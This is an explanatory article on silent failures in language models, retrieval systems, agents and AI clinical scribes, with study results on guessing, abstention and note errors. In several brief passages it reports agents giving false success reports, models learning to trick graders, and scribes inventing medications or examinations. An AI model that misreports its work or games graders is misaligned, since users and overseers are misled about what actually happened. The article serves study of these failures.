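# Silent failure in AI agents and retrieval systems: confident answers that are wrong or incomplete

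## What is a silent failure, and how do these systems produce an answer?

A silent failure is an output that seems finished and correct but is wrong or incomplete, with no sign of a problem in the output or in the system's monitoring. Any software can fail this way. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can easily do so because they write wrong answers as fluently as right ones.

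In an invented example, a customer asks an online shop's support assistant whether she can still return headphones that arrived 40 days ago. The assistant searches the shop's help pages, finds one that allows returns for 60 days, and tells her she can. The shop cut the period to 30 days last spring, but nobody deleted the old page. The search tool reports success, the model completes its reply, and the log records a resolved conversation. The customer sends the headphones back, and the warehouse refuses them.

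A crash would have done her less harm, because everyone involved would have known that there was no answer. A refusal ("I can't help with returns") would have sent her to a human. An openly uncertain answer, such as "I found two return periods and can't tell which applies", would have left her with more work, but it would also have warned her that the return period was in doubt. Declining to answer, or saying that the answer cannot be determined, is called abstention. A general disclaimer that AI can make mistakes doesn't give the same warning, because it appears under every reply, whether the reply is right or wrong.

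Reliability engineers already had terms for most of this. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004), a standard vocabulary in the field, distinguishes content failures (the information is wrong) from timing failures (it comes too early or too late). It also distinguishes signaled failures from unsignaled ones. The headphones answer is an unsignaled content failure. The paper reserves "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all, which is close to the opposite of what people who work on language models now mean by it.

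### Gray failure, and who is looking

Cloud services can also fail their users while their monitors detect no problem. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), which draws on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud service, defines gray failure as a state in which at least one application using a system detects a problem that the system's own monitor does not. In the paper's simplest example, the part of a server that handles requests is stuck, but another part keeps sending "heartbeats", the regular signals that show a machine is running. A monitor that relies on heartbeats registers the server as healthy even though clients get no reply. In some Azure incidents, virtual machines had severe network problems, but their heartbeats reached the monitor by a local route that bypassed the broken connection, so no repair began until a user complained.

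The support assistant fits this pattern. Its dashboard showed normal replies, response times and error codes, but no component checked whether the customer got the right return period. She was worse off than the cloud user in one respect, because an application on a failing network detects the failure, while she saw no sign of a problem until the warehouse wrote to her. Wu (2026) makes this point in *When Errors Become Narratives* about agents that turn an internal error into a believable false report. Wu argues that in a gray failure the monitor receives no signal of the problem, whereas these agents give the person a false signal.

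Wu kept records of a personal assistant running about 40 scheduled jobs. In eight weeks it had 22 incidents in which, for some period, every automated indicator stayed green although the system was failing or had failed. The system had 4,286 unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of code) and 827 further checks. A human found roughly 70% of the silent failures by reading the output and noticing something odd. That share comes from one system with one attentive operator, and it favours human detection because problems caught by a test were never counted as silent incidents. It also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed yet.

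Whether an error is silent depends on the checks in use, so the same error can go unnoticed in one company and be caught in another. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 records of AI agents working on two security-focused sets of tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which the code passed its unit tests but did not meet the security requirements. Anyone examining the code for security could have found the flaws, but the unit tests did not check for them.

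One popular check puts the same question to a system several times and flags the answer if the replies disagree. It misses errors that the system repeats every time. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) found that, with five replies per question, this method could catch at most 41% of the wrong answers from a standard retrieval system, because the replies agreed in the remaining cases. Even with twenty replies per question, 68% of the errors on one set of questions showed no disagreement.

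### How a language model writes text

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. This probability is written $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$, where $x_1, \dots, x_t$ are the tokens so far. The software around the model picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until the answer is complete. Developers set the adjustable numbers by training the model, first to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and then, using examples and feedback, to give more useful answers.

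A model that writes one token at a time can still plan ahead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The concept "rabbit" was active before the model began the line that would end in that word. When researchers suppressed the concept, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". But nothing in the basic loop checks a sentence against the facts, so it treats a true statement and a false one alike if they are equally likely continuations.

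The same research located one place where a warning can get lost inside the model. Claude has a circuit, active by default, that leads it to reply that it has too little information. When a question concerns something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a second group of features switches the default off and the model answers. Sometimes a name is familiar and the facts are not. The default can then switch off anyway, and the model produces something plausible and false. The researchers could cause this on purpose: after they activated the "known answer" features, Claude repeatedly answered that Michael Batkin, a person unknown to it, plays chess. Their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts, so this is probably one route to a false answer among several. (Training that rewards guessing is another part of the story.)

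Information can also be lost before the model starts its answer. A model works only from its training and the text in its context window, which holds a fixed amount. When a conversation or a set of documents outgrows the window, the surrounding software may cut the oldest part. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, points out that this produces no failure signal, because the model has no sign that the missing text ever existed. An instruction from the first page of a long conversation can be lost this way while the model continues to write fluently.

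### How retrieval-augmented generation works

A language model's training data ends at some date and doesn't include a company's private files. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A RAG system searches a document collection and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which writes the answer from them. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a RAG system of the kind companies run and traced its wrong answers back through each stage. Most of the examples below come from their work.

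In the first stage, before anyone asks a question, software splits every document into chunks, passages short enough to search and to fit into the context window. A cut in the wrong place separates a fact from the words that identify it. For example, one system was asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The answer was that the country faces the ocean where 60% of the world's typhoons form, but the chunk containing it referred to the Philippines only as "the country". The search therefore ranked the chunk low, and the system gave a vague answer about location, climate and topography. In another case, the cut removed the sentence that named a travel firm's new online booking platform, and the system replied that the platform "is not specified". The document does specify it, so the reply misinforms the user even though it looks like honest abstention.

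Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places the text in a kind of map where passages with similar meanings lie close together. The system later converts the user's question in the same way and measures how near each chunk lies, commonly by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$\cos(q,c) = \frac{q \cdot c}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}$$

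Here $q$ is the question's list and $c$ is the chunk's, and a value near 1 means that they point the same way. The score measures similarity, not whether the chunk is true or current, so an old returns page and its replacement, which use nearly the same words, will probably get nearly the same score. LlamaIndex makes a widely used toolkit for building these systems, and its *RAG Failure Mode Checklist* lists other problems at this stage. Outdated copies stay in the index after someone has updated the source. If an engineer changes the embedding model without rebuilding the index, questions that used to work bring up irrelevant passages. If a service goes live before its index is fully built, some answers come back incomplete.

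The system then ranks the chunks by similarity to the question and keeps the top few. Many systems add a reranker, a second model that scores those candidates against the question and passes on a shorter list. A system without a minimum score will pass on the top-ranked chunks even if none of them answers the question. One question asked which stock exchange a company called Retail Emporium trades on. The documents did not contain the answer, but the test system ranked irrelevant chunks that mentioned New York highly and answered "The New York Stock Exchange". Another question asked what sentences two defendants had received. The retrieved passages mentioned both cases but lacked the second defendant's sentence, and the reply gave only the first defendant's sentence of four years.

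In the last stage, the software adds the chosen chunks to the prompt alongside the question, and the model writes an answer. The model may misread the chunks, or treat missing information as evidence that something did not happen. For example, one system was asked how much a firm raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. Its chunks were about 2018 but did not mention fundraising, and it answered that the firm had raised nothing.

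Of 832 wrong answers to English questions, an automatic classifier attributed 272 to writing, 262 to retrieval, 239 to chunking and 59 to reranking. It matched human judgement on the stage only 57.8% of the time. Human annotators reviewed 377 confirmed errors and attributed 161 to retrieval and 93 to writing. They looked for the earliest stage that failed, which biases their count towards the start of the pipeline, and the system was not finely tuned. Still, both counts place at least two thirds of the errors before the writing stage, and a better writing model can't restore text it never received.

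An answer with sources attached can still be wrong. *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, a 2026 test of commercial products, found that most wrong answers came with retrieved evidence. According to the paper, the retrieved passages were typically relevant to the topic but didn't settle the question, and the model answered anyway. In a pilot run, a third of one product's failures occurred even though the retrieved text contained the right answer, and the system either declined to answer or got it wrong.

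### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps by calling tools. The model itself only produces text. The harness, the ordinary program code around it, does everything else. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the point that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing model and harness together. The loop runs like this:

1. The harness gives the model the goal, a list of available tools and the record of what has happened so far.
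2. The model writes either a final answer or a tool call, a request to outside software such as "count the samples that match these two conditions".
3. The harness runs the request and adds the response to the record.
4. The loop starts again, until the model writes a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

The model gets information about the outside world only from the text returned at step 3. If a response is wrong but well formed, every later step builds on it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research databases for this weakness. The study sent requests with deliberate but plausible mistakes to each database through its API, the interface that lets one program send requests to another. Ten databases ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the count for the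 whole unfiltered collection, along with the standard code for success. The worst of these counts was 691 times too large. Three databases dropped a filter because its value contained a typo. Six of the 14 databases that allowed the test returned fewer records than requested, without an error. In all, 11 of the 15 failed silently in at least one way. The experiment measured how databases treat faulty requests, not how often agents send them.

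An agent's final answer can also be false, such as "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation. Anthropic therefore separates the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the outside system when the agent finishes. A monitor that reads only the agent's final message will count the failed booking as a success.

### Commission and omission, groundedness and truth

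Wrong outputs can contain two kinds of error, commission errors and omissions. A commission error is a statement in the output that is false or that the source does not support. An omission is information that the source establishes and the task requires, but the output leaves out. Commission errors are easier to find, since a checker can take each sentence and look for its support. An omission leaves no sentence to check, so the checker has to know what the full answer should contain.

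That asymmetry distorts scores. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) shows that a model can look perfectly faithful by stating one safe fact and leaving out everything else. The researchers had models explain Formula 1 race strategy because public timing data allowed them to list every relevant, checkable fact about each decision. Most documents have no such list. When the researchers scored models on coverage as well as accuracy, the ranking reversed, and the same happened with weather data.

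Groundedness is the share of an output's statements that its source material supports. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of agents that answer questions about company documents, scores groundedness and correctness separately because an answer can match the available evidence and still be incorrect, or contain the expected answer alongside unsupported claims. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) adds the case of a model that doesn't use the material it received but happens to be right. A score based only on the final answer can't distinguish this case from proper use of the source.

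The table uses the invented shop again. Under the shop's current rules, customers can return anything except opened headphones within 30 days. They pay the return postage, and the shop promises refunds within five working days.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded: a retrieved passage supports it | "You can return items within 30 days." The same passage excludes opened headphones, and the reply leaves that out: an omission. | "You can return items within 60 days." The reply copies the old page faithfully: a commission error. |
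| Not grounded: no retrieved passage supports it | "Refunds take up to five working days." The model guessed and was right: a commission error all the same, because the source gives no support. | "Return postage is free." The model made it up: a commission error. |

A check that compares each statement with the retrieved passages can flag both replies in the bottom row, but it passes both in the top row, including the one that cost the customer her refund.

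## Why do language models guess instead of saying they cannot tell?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models guess for much the same reason students guess on exam questions they can't answer. A blank earns nothing, and a guess might be right. ("Hallucination" is the usual term for a plausible false statement.) Developers compare and improve their models using benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake.

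Suppose a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right. Under this scoring, the expected number of points is

$$\text{guess: } p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p \qquad\qquad \text{abstain: } 0$$

Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever $p$, the chance of being right, is above zero. A model with no information about someone's birthday still has a 1-in-365 chance of a point if it names a date. Over thousands of questions those points add up, and a model that guesses will outrank an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know".

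Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade each answer from 1 to 10, and its grading instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may score below a fair answer that contains false statements. Four of the ten use language models for grading, so a confident but wrong guess may occasionally be marked correct.

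OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion article for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks o4-mini higher, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

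### A penalty that makes abstention worthwhile

The proposed repair is to take points away for wrong answers. Choose a confidence threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, and let a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points. A right answer still earns 1 and abstention still earns 0. The expected score for answering is now

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive when $p(1-t) > (1-p)\,t$, which simplifies to $p > t$, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

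With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would average $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points by answering, so it should abstain. At 75%, it would average 0. At 90%, it would average $0.9 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6$ points, so it should answer.

On SimpleQA, o4-mini ranks above gpt-5-thinking-mini when errors carry no penalty, but the order reverses once each error loses more than about 0.04 points. With a one-point penalty, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −51. Neither model took the test under a penalty, though, so these scores can't show how the models would have behaved under one.

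Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add two conditions. They want each question to state its confidence threshold for answering, since whether a model should answer or abstain depends on the penalty for a mistake. They also want the penalty in mainstream benchmarks, such as the SWE-bench programming test, because developers can ignore a separate honesty test when dozens of others reward guessing.

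The testing firm Artificial Analysis has begun to penalize wrong answers in part of the index it uses to rank models. One of the index's nine tests, AA-Omniscience, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalize refusals, which is equivalent to setting a confidence threshold of $t = 0.5$ for that test.

### Objections to the incentive account

OpenAI argues that leaderboards that score only accuracy motivate developers to build models that guess. Benchmarks usually measure a model after training, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Reinforcement learning shapes a model's behaviour more directly, because the model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever a grader rewards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on that model, acknowledges that models may learn in this way to be overconfident or to trick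 graders that make mistakes.

Search reduces errors by supplying missing facts, but the scoring argument applies to any system that answers questions, including one with retrieval. When a search returns no clear answer, right-or-wrong scoring still favours a guess.

People also disagree about whether false answers are inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the incentive argument but holds that some false output is guaranteed and that bad scoring adds to it. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a program that never hallucinates because it answers only a fixed list of questions and calculator problems, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because the program avoids errors by refusing nearly everything, which a system that has to answer a wide range of questions can't do.

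For silent failures, the most important objection is that many errors aren't guesses. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, but the right answer is 1. The model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as letters, which makes the letters hard to count. A related model that spells the word out step by step gets it right. Models also repeat falsehoods that were common in their training text. A penalty for wrong answers won't prevent either kind of error if the model assigns its wrong answer a high probability.

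The paper also acknowledges that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories. They don't distinguish a minor error from a dangerous one, and they suit a single factual question better than a biography or a report. They suit omissions least, because penalizing false statements more harshly could encourage shorter, less informative answers.

### Calibration, and why a confident tone tells you little

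The repair assumes that a model has a usable estimate of $p$, which depends on how well the model is calibrated. In a calibrated model, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.7 are right. If a model estimates its chance of being right at 80% when the true figure is 60%, it will answer under the $t = 0.75$ rule and lose 0.6 points per question on average.

Calibration is different from accuracy. A model can be perfectly calibrated and often wrong, as long as it assigns low probabilities to the answers that turn out wrong. In fact, the mathematics links calibration to error. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) showed that a model fresh from its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. The 2025 paper extends the result to cover questions and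 "I don't know" answers. Its argument starts from the observation that writing only valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them:

$$\text{rate of false output} \;\gtrsim\; 2 \times \text{error rate at telling valid statements from false ones}$$

When facts follow a pattern, as spelling does, a model learns to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the lower bound on its error rate falls. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The proof also gives a rule of thumb: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Most companies' files are full of facts like these, where a clause or a lab result may appear in only one document.

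The first stage of training tends to produce good calibration, and later stages can damage it. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities matched how often it was right, but they matched much less well afterwards.

Even when a model's probabilities are good, the reader doesn't see them. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July (or 7 March, if the model put the month first), 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. The spread suggests that the model didn't give any one date a high probability. But the reader sees only the date that the software picked, in the same format as a date that appeared many times in the training data.

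Asking a model how sure it is helps somewhat. *I-CALM* (2026), which studies ways to encourage abstention, reviews earlier comparisons between the confidence models express in words and the probabilities they compute. The two agree only partly, and training on human ratings can make the wording more overconfident. A model generates a phrase such as "I'm certain" the same way it generates the rest of the answer, so the phrase may carry some information but isn't a direct measurement of $p$.

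### When the material doesn't contain the answer

In a retrieval system, the honest reply often depends on the documents retrieved. A model might know plenty about contract law and still be unable to tell what a particular contract provides, because the search returned the wrong pages. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) called a context sufficient if it held enough information to answer the question. They used a language model to sort questions and their retrieved passages into sufficient and insufficient groups, then compared how different models behaved on each.

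The larger models of the time (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5) did very well when the context was sufficient, but when it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Google's smaller Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when it had no documents, and to 66.1% when it had documents that didn't settle the question. Irrelevant or incomplete passages did more harm than none, probably because text on the right topic makes an answer seem available. Blocking every answer with an insufficient context would also block some correct ones, because models sometimes got those questions right by combining a partial passage with what they had learned in training.

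Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) tested the same weakness more broadly in *AbstentionBench*. They ran 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a careful person would decline or query because the answer is unknown, details are missing, a premise is false or the information is outdated. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. That fits the incentive account, since such training typically rewards reaching the right final answer, and an unanswerable problem has no right answer to reach.

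Both studies used models that are now at least one generation old, but the test of commercial retrieval products described earlier showed that models still guessed in 2026.

Abstention can also be false, as when a contract tool reports "no related clause" although the clause is there.

### Inputs that never arrived

Sometimes the material a model needs is missing entirely, because an upload failed or a tool returned nothing. OpenAI tested this case by deleting every image from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers, and asking the questions anyway. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, its earlier reasoning model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with reasoning switched on.

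A user whose chart had failed to upload would have had trouble noticing, because the answer would still have given a value or a trend, as the question asked, with no sign that the chart was missing.

The improvement is large, and OpenAI describes how it came about. During training, the company gave the model tasks that it couldn't complete, including requests with important content removed and tasks whose tools were disabled or returned error codes. It then rewarded the model for admitting the problem. This is close to a direct test of the incentive account: OpenAI changed what it rewarded, and the behaviour changed. (GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways too, so the reward can't take all the credit.)

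| OpenAI's tests, August 2025 | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading answers when the images were missing | 87% | 9% |
| Misleading answers when the browsing tool was broken | 61% | 11% |
| Abstention on AbstentionBench questions that call for it | 44% | 53% |

The first two rows closely resemble the situations OpenAI trained for. The last row covers a much wider range of unanswerable questions, and the gain was only nine points. GPT-5 still failed to abstain on nearly half of them. A model that has learned to report a missing image may still not notice when a document lacks the paragraph it needs.

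### How often current models guess

The latest figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, and the figures below come from the harder version, published in October 2026.

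| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | high | 4% |

The OpenAI figures are from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November. The others are from late October, when the firm published *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The rate depends on the effort setting, which controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. At medium effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4%.

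It is easy to misread these numbers. A rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

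A model can therefore have a high hallucination rate and still make few errors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, and has a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the firm's description implies, about 12% of its answers are wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right, so its hallucination rate would be about 57%. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy, and it also guesses on most of the questions it doesn't get right.

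A model that gets few questions right can still have a low rate if it declines almost everything. The third-lowest rate on the current list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, and the lowest on an earlier version of the test, 1%, belonged to another tiny model. Suppose a model declines 90 questions out of 100, gets 8 wrong and 2 right. Its rate is 8 out of the 98 questions it didn't get right, or about 8%, yet 8 of its 10 answers are wrong. Someone choosing a model needs its accuracy, its rate, and the share of its attempted answers that are wrong, since users will act on the answers a model gives.

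A model's guessing rate can fall sharply without much change in its knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported in September that the rate for OpenAI's top model had dropped from 92% to 51%, with only a modest rise in accuracy. This suggests a good part of the rate reflects how developers train a model to behave when it is unsure. The 59% rate for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra isn't clear evidence that guessing has increased again, because the questions changed between the two measurements.

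AA-Omniscience tests factual recall, so it can't show how the same models behave when given a folder of documents, and it provides little information about omissions. In the same November results, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software code, and Artificial Analysis traced the drop to answers that left out key facts more often.

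## What do AI-written clinical notes get wrong?

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. The doctor should then read, correct and sign the draft, which becomes part of the patient's record, where other clinicians rely on it. The drafts read like competent medical notes even when the recording has gaps. In one test recording, the patient's name was inaudible, and instead of leaving it blank, the scribe filled it in as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug that nobody in the consultation had mentioned.

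*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports this note from an audit of three commercial scribes. The authors work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems. None of the scribes is a Composo product, and the study names them only as Scribes A, B and C.

### How speech becomes a note

A scribe first uses speech-recognition software to turn the recording into a transcript. A language model then writes the note from the transcript, following instructions and a template. Many templates use the SOAP format, which has separate sections for what the patient reports (subjective), what the clinician observes or measures (objective), the diagnosis (assessment) and the plan. A phrase can change meaning when it moves between sections. For example, "red rash on both arms" is the patient's description in the subjective section but the clinician's observation in the objective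 section.

Some information is missing before either step begins. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI and nursing at Columbia University, pointed out in The Hospitalist that a scribe can document only what somebody says aloud. If a doctor notices a swollen ankle but doesn't mention it, the draft won't include it. Fox and colleagues cite a simulation of medication histories in which adding video to the audio removed almost all the omissions.

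Speech-recognition software picks the words that best fit the sounds and the context, so it may replace a rare drug name with a more common one. Scribe C turned Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, into cetirizine, an allergy tablet. The names sound alike, so the error probably happened during transcription, but comparing a finished note with what people said doesn't usually show which step failed.

Mishearing can't explain Scribe A's errors, because the researchers gave it written transcripts, whereas they played audio to the other two. In one consultation the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and immediately took it back: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A's note included "Thumb spica applied". The transcript contained the correction, but the language model still recorded the abandoned plan as completed treatment. Scribe B made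 the same mistake. Fox and colleagues found that the published classifications of scribe mistakes had no category for this error. They saw it in only one consultation, so nobody knows how common it is.

Notes can also attribute facts to the wrong person or occasion. Scribe C recorded that a patient's mother had a cancer, but it was the maternal grandmother who had it. In another consultation, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that advice as given that day. Such errors could arise at either step, if the software confuses two speakers or the model misidentifies whom a sentence is about.

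Scribes B and C both documented physical examination findings for telephone consultations, where no such examination could have taken place. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet Scribe C's note included a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash. The note presented the patient's own description as something the clinician had observed, so a later reader would have no reason to doubt it. A template with a section for examination findings probably makes this error more likely, since the model has suitable text to put there.

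### One note in three

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through the three products and collected 565 notes. Scribe A produced two notes for each consultation, from two templates. In 57 of the consultations, British clinicians spoke with actors. Another 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the remaining 40. No real patients took part. The researchers generated most of the notes in August 2026 and the rest in June.

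Language models did most of the checking. Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times, looking for a different kind of error on each of the first eleven passes and for any other errors on the last. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reviewed each of those separately, with instructions to reject it if they could reasonably defend the note. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided. The models upheld 618 of the 5,898, about one in ten.

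The 618 findings came from 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified failure. Several findings can describe the same error, because more than one pass may find it. The estimated number of distinct errors is about 265, although another way of matching duplicates gives 352 to 529. The share of notes with a failure was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C. Scribe A's lower rate would make sense if working from audio adds errors, but the products differ in too many other ways to be sure, and the researchers warn against ranking them.

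The consultations that the researchers wrote did not inflate the failure rate. Although 30 of them included deliberate traps for the scribes, only 18.3% of the notes on those consultations had a verified failure, compared with 43.4% for the British recordings.

A fairer objection is that none of the scribes had access to a patient record. In many clinics the record would supply the patient's name and sex, and the software would know the date of the visit. Setting aside invented identities lowers the share of notes with a failure from 31.3% to 27.3%, and setting aside invented dates as well lowers it to 24.8%. So the missing record accounts for only a minority of the failing notes. The 24.8% isn't an estimate for scribes connected to a record, because they might still get names wrong and the record might prevent other errors too.

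| Largest groups of errors | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations | Scribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medication missing or wrong | 111 | 47 | 33 | A, B, C |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | A, B, C |
| Diagnosis stated aloud but missing from the note | 53 | 32 | 22 | A |
| Vague times turned into calendar dates | 44 | 20 | 17 | B, C |
| Examinations documented for remote consultations | 42 | 13 | 10 | B, C |

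The medication group includes some of the most dangerous errors. During a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin early when they suspect a heart attack, so the false entry could lead someone to withhold it. In another note, Scribe B halved a dose of paracetamol, recording 500 mg four times a day when the doctor had specified up to two 500 mg tablets four times a day. Scribe C replaced a patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.

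The missing diagnoses all came from Scribe A. In one case, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis, so the next doctor would see a plan without the reason for it. Both of Scribe A's templates had the problem, which suggests a flaw in how the product formats its notes.

In two smaller groups of errors, the notes recorded possibilities as facts. They listed an electrocardiogram as performed that day when the patient still had to book it, and recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. By contrast, the invented dates seem mostly harmless. One patient's pain had "started yesterday", and Scribe C dated it to mid-morning on 9 August 2026. The reviewing models rated only 2 of the 44 date findings as high importance.

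The study graded 476 of 617 findings as critical on a written clinical scale, meaning they could plausibly change treatment or affect safety. Earlier steps had already removed most of the trivial errors, so this proportion, about three quarters, doesn't apply to scribe errors overall.

Two clinicians then checked samples without knowing which candidates the panel had upheld. One, a physician and co-author, agreed with 20 of 21 upheld findings. The other, who had no part in the study, agreed with 12 of 12. But the clinicians also accepted as real errors all 13 rejected candidates that the researchers had mixed in, so their agreement may not be strong support for the panel's findings. The panel may have rejected genuine errors, or clinicians may tend to agree with a list of suspected errors, and the samples are too small to tell which.

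### How the reviewer's instructions change the error rate

Fox and colleagues tested how much the result depended on the panel's strictness. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review every candidate again. They changed only the instruction and kept the model, notes, transcripts and settings the same.

The original, sceptical instruction told the reviewer to reject a candidate error if the note was at all defensible or if the reviewer was in doubt. The new instruction asked for the standard of an informal check before signing, which meant upholding a candidate if a reasonable person would want it corrected, even if the error was minor or arguable. Claude Opus 5 upheld 9.3% of the candidates under the sceptical instruction and 79.0% under the new one.

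| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidate errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | sceptical | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | sceptical | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel of models | sceptical | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | sign-off | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The share of the same 115 notes judged to contain an error therefore ranges from 28% to 97%, depending on how errors are judged. Neither figure is the true rate, because there is no agreed line between an error and an acceptable choice of wording. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.5 nearly doubled the share of notes judged to contain an error, even with the same sceptical instruction. The headline figure of 31.3% is near the low end of the range, where the standard for counting an error is strict.

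This makes a published error rate hard to interpret on its own. A company that reports a 5% rate may have a better scribe than one that reports 30%, or it may have a more lenient reviewer. Two scribe vendors have reported that the error rates for their own products changed with the method of review. One vendor's rate fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when it counted reasonable clinical inferences as supported. The other found errors in 24.4% of its notes with an automated reviewer and in 6.2% of the same notes with clinicians working unaided.

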